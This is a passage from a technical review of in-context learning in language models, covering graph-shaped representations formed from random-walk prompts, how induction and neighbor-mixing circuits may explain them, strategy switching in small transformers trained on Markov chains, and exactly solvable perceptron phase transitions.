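The constant pattern (k = 0) doubles, but PCA subtracts it. The sine and cosine waves with one cycle now dominate, so they become the first two principal components, and the plot shows the ring. Park and colleagues derived this spectral embedding from energy minimization, but here it appears only because each word picked up a trace of its neighbors, without any minimization or inference that the words form a ring.

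The example assumes that the heads add the neighbor's vector unchanged. A real head first passes it through a linear map, which the post lists as a limitation. If this map sent the copied information into directions at right angles to all the original word vectors, the spread of wave k would be proportional to 1 + cos²(2πk/10). This is largest for k = 5, the pattern that alternates from word to word, so the first component would separate odd from even positions and the ring would not stand out. Neighbor mixing explains the ring only if the copied information partly lines up with the original vectors.

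There is some evidence that it does. When the researchers plotted individual occurrences instead of averages, the vectors for "math" tended to lie between the average positions of "math" and "plane" when the word followed "plane", and between those of "math" and "egg" when it followed "egg". Other word pairs showed a similar pattern.

*In context learning representations, byproduct or mechanism?*, an independent replication by jackransome, found that different walks put the grid in almost the same directions of the model's vector space when each word kept its place on the grid. When the words were shuffled, the directions were barely related. Mixing also explains this result. In the ring example, the horizontal direction is a sum of the word vectors weighted by their horizontal positions, so rearranging the words gives a new direction.

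### Averaging over the context and over the layers

A real model has many layers, and each can mix again. On the ring of ten, a second mixing step would raise the share of the one-cycle waves from 60% to 77%. Yang, Tanaka and Hu (2025), in *Provable Low-Frequency Bias of In-Context Learning of Representations*, prove a general result of this kind for a simplified transformer that reads a random walk. They take the attention patterns as given and don't derive them from the vectors. Their main assumptions are:

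1. Attention doesn't concentrate on the start of the prompt. The first j of k positions receive at most a share ψj/k of the weight, where ψ is a constant.
2. Each pattern selects words according to the current word. It attends to earlier occurrences of that word, to its neighbors in the graph, or to all words. Within the selected group, each word receives attention in proportion to how often it has occurred, up to an error of ψ/√k.
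3. Any remaining attention goes to the first token of the prompt, whatever the current word is.

The first part of the result concerns context. With high probability, the vector v_k at position k comes close to a fixed vector z for the word at that position:

‖v_k − z‖ ≤ γ/√k

γ grows only slowly with the total length of the prompt. If the bound is 1 at token 100, it is about 0.5 at token 400 and 0.25 at token 1,600.

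The second part concerns layers. From one layer to the next, attention changes the fixed vector of a word x as follows:

new zₓ = ρ_A·zₓ + ρ_B·(average z of x's neighbors) + terms that are the same for every word

ρ_A is the share of attention that goes to the word itself, and ρ_B is the share that goes to its neighbors. PCA removes the terms that all words have in common. On the ring, each layer multiplies wave k by ρ_A + ρ_B·cos(2πk/10). Real transformers add each layer's result to the residual stream, which increases this factor by 1. Slowly varying patterns therefore grow relative to rapidly varying ones at every layer. This also assumes that the layer's other computations don't amplify the rapid patterns enough to cancel the advantage. The theorem describes the limit in which first the prompt length and then the number of layers goes to infinity, whereas Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers.

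This bound contains no critical context size. The true error could still drop suddenly while staying under the bound, but the theory gives no reason to expect that. The theory also can't predict when a grid will become visible, because the constants are unknown.

Yang and colleagues use the theory to reinterpret the fall in energy as a consequence of the averaging, whereas Park and colleagues had proposed energy minimization as the mechanism. In Llama-3.1-8B, the total energy, corrected for scale, fell from layer to layer, while the energy in the two smoothest patterns rose. This would explain why the energy never reaches zero. The theory also accounts for the distorted grid, because attention gives frequent words more weight, which effectively changes the strength of the links.

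In a further test, they replaced 1% of the steps in a walk with jumps to random words. Once the context was long enough, the model's predictions contained no such jumps. Yang and colleagues had predicted this, but copying would produce the same result, since valid successors soon outnumber the occasional wrong one in the context.

The evidence for the assumptions about attention is weaker than the theorem requires. Yang and colleagues report that over 72% of the attention in Llama-3.1-8B goes to the current word, its neighbors or the first token, but attention to the first token carries no information about the graph. On a 4×4 grid, a word and its neighbors make up more than a quarter of a typical walk, so attention spread evenly over the context would still put more than a quarter of its weight on them. The 72% figure also doesn't show whether attention is proportional to frequency.

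A previous-token head violates that condition because it puts all its weight on whichever neighbor came last. As a result, in plots of individual occurrences from the last 200 tokens of a 1,400-token walk, the vectors for "math" still form separate clusters depending on the preceding word. In Yang and colleagues' theory, these clusters should eventually merge, but the bound allows for slow merging, so the plots don't refute it. They do suggest that part of the averaging over neighbors happens when the researchers compute the class-mean representations, rather than inside the model.

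### Why the geometry appears late

Previous-token heads already work at the start of the prompt, but the grid becomes clearly visible only much later. *In-context learning of representations can be explained by induction circuits* acknowledges that its account doesn't explain this delay.

A word with three equally likely neighbors must occur 5.5 times on average before each has preceded it at least once. For 16 words, that takes about 88 tokens. Mixing alone therefore predicts a recognizable grid within roughly the first hundred tokens, but in the ring experiment of Kowalyshyn and colleagues, the layout was only partly visible after 200 tokens.

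Part of the answer may be that real word vectors, unlike random ones, differ in many ways that reflect meaning. If some of those differences are large, they will fill the first principal components even after mixing. The graph could then be present early but hidden in smaller components, as it was for the scrambled days of the week.

Matsutani, Kojima and colleagues (2026) provide some support for this in *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs*. They trained a linear probe, a simple readout fitted to the model's vectors, to identify which pairs of words are neighbors. In Alibaba's Qwen3 models, the probe performed well above chance on walks of only 48 to 80 words. The comparison is indirect because the models differ and a trained probe can detect a weak signal that a PCA plot would not show.

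It is still unclear why the graph grows until it dominates the plot. The gradual averaging in Yang and colleagues' theory could explain this, but it predicts a smooth rise rather than a sudden one. Researchers could test this explanation by switching off the previous-token heads only during the first half of a long prompt. This should weaken the geometry in the second half if it depends on what earlier layers and positions have accumulated. If each vector only mixes with its immediate predecessor, the second half should look normal.

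### Moving a word on the map

If the geometry guides the model's predictions, changing a word's position in it should change the next word. Park and colleagues tried this in an appendix. They took the vector of the last word in the prompt, say "apple", and picked another word in the graph as the target, say "rope". Then they replaced the vector's first two principal-component coordinates with those of the average vector for "rope" and left everything else alone. They repeated this for 1,000 prompts and every possible target, and counted how often the model's most probable next word was a neighbor of the target:

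| Change to the vector | Ring | Grid | Honeycomb |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.20 | 0.17 | 0.07 |
| Random vector | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.06 |
| First two components | 0.61 | 0.57 | 0.30 |
| First three components | 0.77 | 0.68 | 0.42 |

The rate isn't zero without a change, partly because two words can share a neighbor.

Changing two of 4,096 coordinates was usually enough to redirect the prediction on the ring and the grid, which is direct evidence that the leading components affect the output. Park and colleagues call their method "rather rudimentary" and conclude that the components have some causal effect but don't fully explain the predictions.

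The experiment doesn't show that the model uses the components as a map. Giving "apple" the coordinates of "rope" also makes its vector more similar to the vector for "rope". An induction circuit could then find earlier occurrences of "rope" and copy what followed them, which would be neighbors of "rope". The effect of the third component is some evidence for this explanation. A ring needs only two dimensions, so a third should add little to a map of it, but the third component raised the success rate from 0.61 to 0.77, perhaps by making the two words easier to confuse.

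Leaving one of the target's links out of the prompt could show whether the model uses a map of the graph or only copies from the prompt. Only a model that uses a map should still give some probability to the neighbor at the other end of the missing link, because the rest of the graph shows where that neighbor is.

Deleting the geometry leads to the same ambiguity. When jackransome removed the three directions that held most of the grid, accuracy over 1,500-token prompts fell from 89.4% to 69.5%. Removing three random directions left it at 89.7%. Switching off 32 of what the post calls "copy heads" reduced accuracy to 28%, or to 20%, close to chance, when the three directions were also removed. jackransome concludes that the geometry is a significant part of how these heads contribute to the task.

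However, the three directions are also among those that separate the 16 words most, and a copying circuit has to tell the words apart. Removing the directions could therefore disrupt copying even if nothing in the model uses the layout. The random directions are a weak control, since three out of 4,096 typically account for less than 0.1% of the differences between words. A fairer control would remove three directions that separate the words equally well but don't show the grid.

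Kowalyshyn and colleagues replaced the whole vector instead of a few coordinates. They prepared a grid prompt and a ring prompt that ended in the same word, and copied the final word's vector from one run into the other. At a late layer, this transferred almost all of the preference for neighbors in the source prompt's graph. The preference extended to links that the receiving prompt had never shown, and they take this as evidence that the model does more than replay local transitions.

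That conclusion doesn't follow, because although the receiving prompt lacked the links, the vector came from the other prompt, where they could appear over 1,400 tokens. By a late layer, the vector may already contain the next words that a copying circuit has selected. The experiment shows that the final word's vector determines the prediction, but not how the model arrived at it.

They also tried activation steering, which adds a fixed vector to the model's activations. Their vector was the average difference between grid runs and ring runs. Adding five times this vector to ring prompts moved the predictions 45% of the way toward the grid, and subtracting it had the opposite effect. A random vector of equal length and a vector computed from shuffled labels both did almost nothing. A single vector that works for many words is harder to explain by copying one word pair at a time. But grid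 walks visit the middle of the grid more often than the edge, so the vector might work partly by favoring the words in the middle. The vector was also much less effective for particular links that the prompt had not shown, where a true map would help most.

### Using the layout after a delay or for a new task

Lepori and colleagues asked whether models can use the layout for anything other than continuing the walk. The open-weight models they tested struggled to predict a valid next word when the walk was in the user's message instead of the model's own reply, even though the geometry was just as good. Extending the walk to 1,500 tokens didn't help.

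The induction-circuit account predicts this failure. An induction head searches for earlier occurrences of the last token. That token is the current word when the walk is in the reply, but it is a formatting token when the walk is in the user's message, so the head searches for the wrong token. The result shows that good geometry isn't sufficient for good predictions, but the model may still use the geometry while it continues a walk.

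A second task required the layout more directly. After the walk, the prompt gave examples of a rule such as "two steps down", each pairing a word with the word two places below it, and the model had to apply the rule to a new word. Copying from the walk can't give the answer, because the two words in each example are never next to each other in it.

The open-weight models did poorly overall. Their best results were about 40%, on the 4×4 grid, for both a one-step and a two-step rule, which is close to what simple guessing would achieve. Lepori and colleagues calculate that choosing a random neighbor would score 33% on the one-step rule. A model could also score 33% on the two-step rule by elimination. Only eight words on the grid have another word two places below them, and the prompt used six of these as examples. The six examples and their answers take up twelve of the sixteen words. Ruling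 out those twelve and the word in the question leaves three candidates to guess from.

When the prompt listed each word's coordinates, some models scored above 75% on the same grid, so the rule was not the main obstacle. Three practice rounds, each with a 500-token walk and three examples, didn't make the models much better at using a layout they had to infer.

Lepori and colleagues also found that the word vectors within the examples matched the grid less well than those within the walk. So the model lacked a complete map at the positions where it was working on the rule. Neighbor mixing would also explain this. Every word in the walk follows one of its neighbors, but a word in the examples follows a formatting token or a word from two places away, so its vector no longer picks up information from its neighbors.

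Reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, had partial success. Lepori and colleagues tested four from 2025: GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Some did fairly well when the words formed a line, but accuracy fell sharply on grids. With explicit coordinates, both Gemini models were almost always right. Telling the models in advance that the layout was a grid of a given size improved their scores, but not to perfect accuracy. Limiting Gemini 2.5 Pro to 128 tokens of reasoning often lowered its scores, while switching off reasoning in Flash sometimes raised Flash's scores considerably.

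These results provide little evidence about geometry, since the researchers had no access to the models' internal vectors. A reasoning model could also list the links in its written steps and work out the layout from the list. The scores also don't show what later models can do.

### Demonstrations that change the use but not the geometry

Matsutani and colleagues improved open models' performance on the two-step task by putting complete demonstrations before the question, each with its own walk, examples of the rule, and answer. Every demonstration used the same kind of grid but assigned the words to different places, so the model couldn't copy the answer from an earlier demonstration. They tested three Qwen3 models on five layouts with up to 32 demonstrations. Accuracy improved in every case, leveling off as demonstrations were added. It also improved when the demonstrations used a different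 layout from the question.

This seems to conflict with the failed practice rounds in Lepori and colleagues' experiment. But that experiment used different models and only three practice rounds, which kept every word in the same place, so it isn't clear which difference matters.

Adding demonstrations hardly changed the geometry of the walk in the question. The probe identified neighbors about as well with 32 demonstrations as with none, and the normalized Dirichlet energy stayed about the same. But the layout moved into different directions of the vector space, so a probe fitted to prompts with demonstrations failed on prompts without them.

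To test whether the model used this information, Matsutani and colleagues repeatedly fitted a probe and removed the directions it had found. As a control, they removed random directions at right angles to those. Relative to this control, removing the graph directions hurt predictions more when the prompt contained demonstrations. The same layout can therefore have almost no effect on predictions in one context and a causal role in another. Matsutani and colleagues point out that the control doesn't account for other information relevant to the task, so the removed directions may also have helped the model tell the words apart.

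## Small transformers that switch algorithms as the context grows

In a large model, copying is hard to distinguish from other methods that would produce the same predictions. This is easier in small transformers trained on artificial data, because researchers can write each possible method as a formula and compare its predictions with the model's. In *Competition Dynamics Shape Algorithmic Phases of In-Context Learning*, Park and colleagues did this for the two-layer transformers that changed how they predicted as the context size changed.

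Their training data came from a fixed set of Markov chains with ten states. Set sizes ranged from 4 to 2,048 chains. A chain is a table T with ten rows, where T(i, j) is the probability that state j follows state i. Each row came from a flat Dirichlet distribution, which makes every possible set of ten probabilities equally likely. To produce a training sequence, the researchers picked one chain and ran it for 512 steps, with one token per state. They tested the models on the training chains and on new chains generated in the same way.

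### Four ways to predict the next state

In a retrieval strategy, the model identifies which training chain produced the prompt and uses the table it has memorized for that chain. In an inference strategy, the model estimates the probabilities from the prompt alone. Either kind can use counts of single tokens or token pairs, which gives four strategies.

Let N be the number of tokens read and i the current state. Let c(j) be the number of times state j has appeared, c(i, j) the number of times j has followed i, and c(i) the number of earlier appearances of i.

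- Single-token inference: P(j) = c(j)/N
- Pair inference: P(j) = (1 + c(i, j)) / (10 + c(i))
- Retrieval: P(j) = Σ wₙ Tₙ(i, j), summed over the training chains

In retrieval, the weight wₙ is proportional to chain n's frequency in training times the likelihood of the prompt under that chain. Pair retrieval calculates this likelihood by multiplying together the probabilities Tₙ of the transitions in the prompt. Single-token retrieval instead multiplies together the chain's long-run frequencies of the states in the prompt. It ignores the order of the states when identifying the chain, but still predicts from that chain's transition table.

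For the prompt "3 7 3 7 3 1 3", single-token inference gives state 3 a probability of 4/7 and state 7 a probability of 2/7. Pair inference uses only the states that followed the three earlier 3s, which were 7 twice and 1 once. It gives state 7 a probability of 3/13, state 1 a probability of 2/13, and each of the other eight states a probability of 1/13.

Retrieval needs much less context than inference if the prompt comes from a training chain. Guessing evenly among ten states has a loss of ln 10 = 2.30 nats per token, while a predictor that knows the chain has an average loss of 1.93 nats. Each token can therefore provide at most about 0.37 nats of information about which chain generated the prompt. Identifying one of 2,048 equally likely chains requires ln 2,048 = 7.6 nats, or at least 20 tokens. Pair inference still has a noticeable error after several hundred tokens.

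### Testing which strategy a model follows

Park and colleagues tested whether a model relies on pairs by shuffling the tokens of the prompt. Shuffling preserves the single-token counts but destroys the order, so it should worsen predictions only if the model uses pairs. They divided the increase in error by the error of a predictor that knows only the state frequencies.

A second test detects retrieval. The researchers generated as many new chains as there were in the training set, then gave the model a prompt from a chain in neither set. If the model's predictions were closer to some training chain than to any of the new chains, it was drawing on memorized tables.

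The researchers also fitted the model's probabilities as a weighted average of the four strategies' probabilities, with nonnegative weights that summed to one. The fit was almost perfect, with slightly larger errors where the dominant strategy was changing. When they added four arbitrary strategies, these received almost no weight. The same weights had to fit many prompts at once, so the result suggests that the model blends strategies within a prompt. If the model had used only one strategy for each prompt, shared weights would have fitted poorly wherever the strategies disagreed.

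These tests mapped which strategy dominated at each training time and number of chains, with a standard context of 400 tokens. The maps don't show what happens as a prompt grows.

### What changes with context size

The results for context size are in the paper's appendices. With 16 training chains and 26,357 training steps, the error on new chains rose and then fell as the context grew, while the error on training chains only fell. With 32 chains, a well-trained model mostly used pair retrieval in short contexts and single-token inference in long ones.

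Retrieval can get worse with more context because the right chain isn't in the training set. After a few tokens, the weights are spread over many training chains, so the prediction is close to their average. With more tokens, the weight concentrates on the closest match. For rows of ten random probabilities, predicting all ten outcomes equally gives a loss 0.37 nats higher than using the true row, and using a randomly chosen wrong row gives a loss 0.90 nats higher. The closest training chain is better than a random one, but Park and colleagues found that it was still farther from the new chain than the average was. In only two dimensions, the closest chain would usually have been the better choice.

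The switch to inference then brings the error down again. In the model with 32 chains, this switch replaced a strategy based on pairs with one based on single tokens, so the larger amount of data that pair counts need can't explain it.

Shuffled prompts produced the opposite curve. The error first fell because the single-token counts were enough to retrieve roughly the right chain. In longer contexts, the error rose slightly as the model switched to pair inference and learned the meaningless transitions created by the shuffling.

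At other combinations of training time and number of chains, models did not switch. Their error followed the curve of a single strategy over the tested context sizes, especially closely for pair inference. The location of any switch also depends on the model, since with vectors four times wider, pair inference required 1,024 chains to appear instead of 64.

The paper's clearest sharp changes occur over training time and the number of chains. For context size, it reports error curves but no transition point or width.

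In a roughly similar experiment with large models, Park and colleagues gave Llama-3.1 models sequences of digits from random chains without telling them how the sequences had been generated. The models predicted better than single-token inference but worse than pair inference, and larger models did better. It is still unknown which strategies the models used.

### Does more context favor the larger table?

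By a standard argument, a short context should favor single-token counts and a long context should favor pair counts. Estimating d parameters from N tokens adds about d/(2N) nats to the expected next-token loss. With ten states, a single-token table has 9 free parameters and a pair table has 10 × 9 = 90, because each row must add up to one.

Pairs make up for this with extra information. In these chains, the state frequencies alone leave an uncertainty of about 2.26 nats per token, while the current state's row leaves 1.93, so pairs are worth 0.33 nats. Pair counts then predict the next token better when

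90/(2N) < 0.33 + 9/(2N)

which happens after about 120 tokens.

Accumulated evidence compares the total loss over the whole prompt. Adding up d/(2n) for every position from 1 to N gives roughly (d/2) ln N. The pair table therefore leads in total once

0.33N > 40.5 ln N

which takes about 820 tokens. Between 120 and 820 tokens, pairs would give better predictions, but a model that judged the tables by their past record would still prefer single tokens, because the pair table would not yet have made up for its bad start.

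The approximation assumes that each state has occurred many times. After 120 tokens, each has occurred only about 12 times, and its row contains ten probabilities. For the pair-inference formula above, which adds one to each count, one can calculate the expected extra loss exactly, assuming that all states occur equally often:

| Tokens read | Extra loss according to d/(2N) | Extra loss with the add-one rule |
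|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2.25 | 0.32 |
| 50 | 0.90 | 0.26 |
| 120 | 0.38 | 0.18 |
| 400 | 0.11 | 0.08 |

The approximation is badly wrong for short contexts. The pair table beats even a single-token table with perfectly accurate frequencies after about 20 tokens, but the approximation implies that after 120 tokens it is still no better than an even guess, which has an extra loss of 0.37 nats. The estimate of 820 tokens is also wrong, because over the first 400 tokens the add-one pair table's extra loss totals about 66 nats, compared with 132 for the perfect single-token table.

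Bayes' rule explains why the crossover disappears. If every row comes from a flat distribution, the add-one rule gives the best possible predictions on average for new chains at every context size, apart from a little information in the first state, so an ideal model would use pair counts from the start. If a trained model uses single-token counts on these chains, there must be another cause, such as the model not having learned the pair circuit well enough.

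The parameter-count approximation works better when pairs carry little information, because the crossover then comes after each state has occurred many times. If pairs carry only 0.01 nats per token, the approximation predicts a crossover at 4,050 tokens, while the add-one rule with nearly uniform rows gives about 3,900.

Models do take the size of a table into account when their training data include both simple and complex chains. Deora, Vasudeva and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Occam's Razor*, trained transformers on an equal mix of simple chains, in which the next state depends only on the last one, and complex chains, in which it depends on the last three. The larger table could fit both, since a simple chain is a special case of a complex one. The models still used pair counts for the simple chains and counts of four-token strings for the complex ones.

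Deora and colleagues explain this with Bayesian evidence. A larger table spreads its prior probability over more possible chains, so it gives less probability to any particular simple one. The larger table's advantage eventually grows in proportion to N when the data require it, but the smaller table's advantage grows only with ln N when the smaller table is enough. A model could therefore become confident much faster that a sequence is complex than that it is simple.

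### Weighing strategies by loss and complexity

*In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) proposes that training works like a choice between two Bayesian predictors. The memorizing predictor M, which corresponds to retrieval, assumes that the prompt comes from one of the training tasks. The generalizing predictor G, which corresponds to inference, assumes that it comes from the wider distribution that produced those tasks.

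The model's output is a weighted average of the two, and the log-odds of M against G are

η = γ t^(1−α) ΔL − ΔC

Here t is the number of training steps and ΔL is how much lower M's loss is on the training data. ΔC is M's extra complexity, which the researchers estimated by compressing the code and data each predictor needs, then raised to a fitted power β. Early in training, the complexity term dominates and the model generalizes. Later, M's lower loss can outweigh its complexity, and the model starts to rely on memorized tasks. With more training tasks, M becomes more complex, so this shift takes longer.

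With only three fitted constants (α, β and γ), the formula predicted the outputs of transformers trained to estimate the mix of balls in an urn, do linear regression or classify items. In regression, it explained 97% of the variance on average. Networks with wider feedforward layers memorized more and had a lower fitted complexity penalty.

The formula doesn't explain a switch of strategy within a prompt. η depends on training time and the number of tasks, so the weight of M is the same at every token, and the predictions change only because M and G each update on the prompt. Wurgaft and colleagues also fitted the model only to sequences from training tasks, whereas Park and colleagues saw the strategies shift on new chains.

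A natural extension would update the balance as well, by adding the evidence from the prompt:

log-odds of M = η + ln P(prompt | M) − ln P(prompt | G)

Suppose η is 20 and G gains 0.1 nats per token on a new task. The two predictors become equally probable after 200 tokens, and G's weight rises from 10% to 90% over 44 tokens. If the gain varies from token to token with a standard deviation of 0.5 nats, the point where the predictors become equally probable varies between prompts by about 70 tokens in either direction. G's weight averaged over prompts would then take nearly 190 tokens to rise from 10% to 90%. A later section describes how researchers have tested models of this kind on large language models.

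### Circuits behind the four strategies

Two strategies can give similar predictions but use different parts of the network. Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, looked for the parts responsible for each strategy. They used the same kind of task, with ten states and two-layer transformers, and found the same four strategies. To trace each circuit, they took one connection between components at a time, replaced the vector it carried with an average vector, and measured how much the output changed.

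| Strategy | What the circuit does |
|---|---|
| Single-token inference | The first attention layer averages over the whole prompt, and a feedforward layer turns the average into probabilities |
| Single-token retrieval | The same average, combined with the current state, selects a memorized row |
| Pair inference | Previous-token heads and induction heads find earlier occurrences of the current state and average what followed them |
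| Pair retrieval | The network encodes each pair of neighboring tokens, averages the codes, and uses the average to select a memorized row |

In pair retrieval, the average of the codes is a "task vector" that identifies the chain. When Gibson and colleagues moved the task vector from a prompt generated by chain B into a prompt generated by chain A, the model predicted according to chain B. This works only if the codes are nonlinear, because if the code for a pair were the sum of a code for its first token and a code for its second, the average would contain only single-token frequencies.

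The averages in both pair circuits tend to change slowly in long prompts, because adding one pair to an average of 200 moves the average by only about half a percent of the distance to the new pair's code. The output could still change steeply if the feedforward layer that reads the task vector reacts strongly to a small movement. Gibson and colleagues didn't test this across context sizes.

The sharp transitions they do report occur during training. Pair inference appeared suddenly, while the change from single-token to pair retrieval was gradual. Pair inference appeared only when the training set contained at least about 94 chains. This threshold depended on how fast the network learned pair inference relative to how fast it memorized the chains. Slowing the learning of pair inference roughly doubled the threshold, and giving the network the identity of the chain, which sped up memorization,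 raised it tenfold. They estimate a second threshold at about 7,000 chains, above which the network can't memorize the set well enough for retrieval to become dominant, however long it trains.

A sudden change during training doesn't imply one over the context. Once the induction heads have formed, their estimate of a row of the transition matrix improves gradually with each new occurrence of the current state.

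### Error that rises before it falls

Outside Markov chains, more examples can also make a model worse before they make it better. On LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, GPT-3's accuracy was 76.2% with no examples, 72.5% with one, and 86.4% with several. *Dual Operating Modes of In-Context Learning* (Lin and Lee, 2024) offers an explanation based on linear regression.

In their setup, training tasks form several groups, each with its own typical inputs and its own typical linear rule. An ideal predictor uses the examples to change the weight it gives each group, which corresponds to retrieval, and to adjust each group's rule, which they call task learning. When the rules within a group vary little, the weights change much faster than the rules do.

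A one-dimensional case shows what this does to the error. Group A has inputs near +1 and slopes near −1. Group B has inputs near −1 and slopes near +1. The prompt has inputs near +1, as in group A, but a true slope of +1, as in group B. Suppose that each input favors A by 0.2 nats, and that the labels are so noisy in training that each one favors B by only about 0.02. Suppose also that after k examples, A's slope has moved from −1 to (−1 + 0.001k)/(1 + 0.001k). The squared error is then:

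| Examples | Weight of group A | Predicted slope | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 55% | −0.10 | 1.2 |
| 10 | 88% | −0.74 | 3.0 |
| 20 | 98% | −0.92 | 3.7 |
| 1,000 | about 100% | 0 | 1.0 |
| 9,000 | about 100% | 0.80 | 0.04 |

The inputs quickly lead the predictor to the wrong group, and correcting that group's rule then takes thousands of examples. The weight follows an S-shaped curve with a width of about six examples, while the rule changes slowly throughout. In one simulation by Lin and Lee, the error rose up to 32 examples, while retrieval dominated, and then fell as learning took over. They prove that the error must rise under certain conditions, one of which is that the misleading group's rule is worse than the prediction made without examples.

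GPT-3's dip has another possible explanation. Lin and Lee note that earlier work attributed it to the unfamiliar structure of a prompt with examples, which can interfere with the model's performance at first. GPT-3's training data aren't divided into known groups, so the regression theory can't show which explanation is right.

The theory also predicts the reverse curve when the examples contain wrong answers. A few examples help the model recognize the task, but many examples teach it the errors. Lin and Lee tested this on GPT-4 with a biased version of addition. They counted how often its answers matched ordinary addition and how often they matched the biased rule:

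| Examples | Matches ordinary addition | Matches the biased rule |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25.0% | 0% |
| 1 | 63.8% | 1.7% |
| 2 | 66.1% | 4.1% |
| 4 | 50.7% | 39.5% |
| 8 | 20.7% | 75.6% |
| 16 | 14.9% | 83.2% |

Most of the change happened between 2 and 8 examples, but we can't tell how steep it was because there is only one measurement in between and the results are averages over prompts.

### Jumps or crossovers

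The findings favor gradual crossovers over abrupt switches. The models of Park and colleagues closely match weighted averages of strategies, which can move gradually from one strategy to another. The weights in Lin and Lee's theory are also smooth functions of the evidence. A smooth change in weights can make the error rise and then fall, so a non-monotonic error curve doesn't require a jump.

A crossover could still be steep, finishing within a few dozen tokens if every token in the prompt provides strong evidence. Nobody has measured this directly in these small transformers, but researchers could do so by repeating the weighted-average fit of Park and colleagues at every context size and comparing individual prompts with the mean. They could then increase the number of states to test whether the change narrows relative to the context size at which it occurs, as a phase transition would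 require.

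## Exactly solvable models of sharp transitions in the number of examples

For some simplified learning problems, mathematicians and physicists can derive the error curve from the definition of the problem instead of fitting it to measurements. The formula shows whether the curve has a jump or a kink, and where.

Most of these derivations use a proportional limit. A learner must work out d unknown numbers from N examples, and both d and N grow to infinity while the ratio α = N/d stays constant. The two grow together because almost any problem becomes easy if only N grows and hopeless if only d does. In this limit, random differences between sets of examples average out, and the error becomes a definite function of α. The dimension d plays the role of system size, which must go to infinity for a true phase transition. A threshold at α_c predicts a switch at about α_c·d examples.

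### A perceptron with binary weights

A perceptron is a one-layer classifier that multiplies each of d input numbers by a weight, adds the results, and outputs the sign of the sum, +1 or −1. In the binary version, every weight is +1 or −1, so there are 2^d possible perceptrons. One of them, the teacher, labels random inputs. The student's task is to recover the teacher from these inputs and their labels.

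Counting the candidates that still fit the examples shows why the student's error jumps. A candidate that differs from the teacher in a fraction f of its weights gives a different label with probability

ε(f) = arccos(1 − 2f)/π

Take d = 1,000 and N = 1,000 examples:

| Weights that differ | Chance of a different label | Candidates of this kind | Average number that fit all 1,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
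| 1 | 2% | 1,000 | about 10⁻⁶ |
| 150 | 25% | about 10¹⁸² | about 10⁵⁵ |

The examples have already ruled out every candidate close to the teacher, while an enormous number of bad candidates still fit them. The student therefore can't approach the teacher gradually. It stays among the bad candidates until further examples rule them all out, leaving only the teacher.

*Phase Transitions of Neural Networks* describes the same competition between error and number of candidates for a student trained with a lot of noise, where the error also jumps. It follows a 1992 calculation by Seung and colleagues.

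Simple arguments put the threshold between 1 and 1.45 examples per weight. Each label carries at most one bit, so identifying one of 2^d perceptrons takes at least d labels. Above 1.45 examples per weight, the average number of wrong perceptrons that fit every example is below one at every distance from the teacher. The true threshold is lower than 1.45 because a few unusual sets of examples leave a huge number of wrong perceptrons, which raises the average above the typical number.

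Physicists found this transition decades ago with the replica method, a non-rigorous technique. *Optimal Errors and Phase Transitions in High-Dimensional Generalized Linear Models* (Barbier, Krzakala and colleagues, 2017) proved that the replica formula is correct. The paper puts the threshold at about 1.249, whereas *Statistical mechanics of continual learning* (2022) and *Learning by Steering the Neural Dynamics* (2025) give 1.245. Solving the proven formula numerically gives about 1.245, so the lower figure seems accurate.

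The jump depends on the weights being discrete. When Barbier and colleagues let some weights be zero and drew the others from a bell curve, the error fell smoothly without a transition, because there are always candidates arbitrarily close to the teacher. *Training a perceptron in a discrete weight space* reports the same contrast in finite systems, where a student with discrete weights learns perfectly but one with continuous weights always has some error.

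### What an ideal in-context learner would show

The student could also be a language model that reads the examples in its prompt. Suppose every prompt has its own randomly chosen teacher, and the model sees N inputs with their labels and must label a new input. An ideal learner starts with all 2^d perceptrons equally likely, discards those that contradict the prompt, and lets the rest vote. Barbier and colleagues' formula gives its error rate:

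| Examples per weight | Wrong labels |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 0.5 | 32% |
| 1.0 | 23% |
| just below 1.245 | 19% |
| above 1.245 | 0% |

The learner's average loss on the next label also falls from about 0.39 nats to zero at the same point, so the scoring method doesn't create this jump.

The loss also explains the location of the threshold, which comes when the labels have supplied all the information needed to identify the teacher. With noiseless labels, the ideal learner gives the whole sequence of labels a probability equal to the fraction of perceptrons that fit them. When only the teacher is left, this fraction is 2^(−d), so the losses up to that point add up to exactly d bits. Over 1.245·d examples, that is an average of 0.8 bits per example.

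In a real prompt d is finite, so the jump is gradual. Near the threshold, each new example raises the log-odds of the teacher against all remaining candidates by about 0.39 nats, so the teacher's probability rises from 10% to 90% over about 11 examples, whether d is 100 or 10,000. The crossover point should vary between prompts, probably by roughly √d examples. As d grows, both the width of the rise and this variation shrink relative to the threshold, as finite-size scaling requires for a true transition.

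### What efficient algorithms can reach

The ideal learner checks 2^d candidates, which is impossible for large d. Barbier and colleagues compare it with generalized approximate message passing, an efficient algorithm that repeatedly improves its estimates of all the weights together. This algorithm finds the teacher only above about 1.493 examples per weight. Between the ideal learner's threshold and this one, the examples determine the teacher but the algorithm fails to find it.

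Barbier and colleagues call this interval the hard phase. They know of no efficient algorithm that does better there and tend to think none exists, but nobody has proved this. "Learning by Steering the Neural Dynamics" lists four algorithms that solve the problem at least outside a window from about 1.0 to 1.5.

A transformer that learned this task would probably jump late, if at all, because it does a limited amount of computation per token and can't search all the candidates. Its depth is also limited. Any fixed number of rounds of message passing improves the estimates by an amount that depends smoothly on α, and the jump appears only when the number of rounds has no limit. If each layer carried out one round, a 32-layer transformer would show a steep crossover rather than a jump, even for infinite d.

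*Learning Source Structure* (2026) compares transformers with an ideal Bayesian predictor on artificial sequences, and gives some idea of how much depth can matter. On sequences with a hidden encoding, a two-layer model's loss exceeded the ideal by up to 0.13 bits per token, with the largest gap partway through the context. With eight layers, the largest gap was about 0.02 bits per token.

No one seems to have trained a transformer on the binary perceptron itself. The closest test is in *In-Context Learning through the Bayesian Prism* (2023), where the hidden weights were also +1 or −1 but the model was given the weighted sum instead of only its sign, which makes the problem much easier. Without noise, a single sum almost always identifies the weights in principle, since different choices of signs give different totals. The paper cites a bound of d/2 examples for exact recovery, which comes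 from a practical method. A sharp improvement near d/2 would therefore show which method the transformer had learned, not when the prompt first contained enough information.

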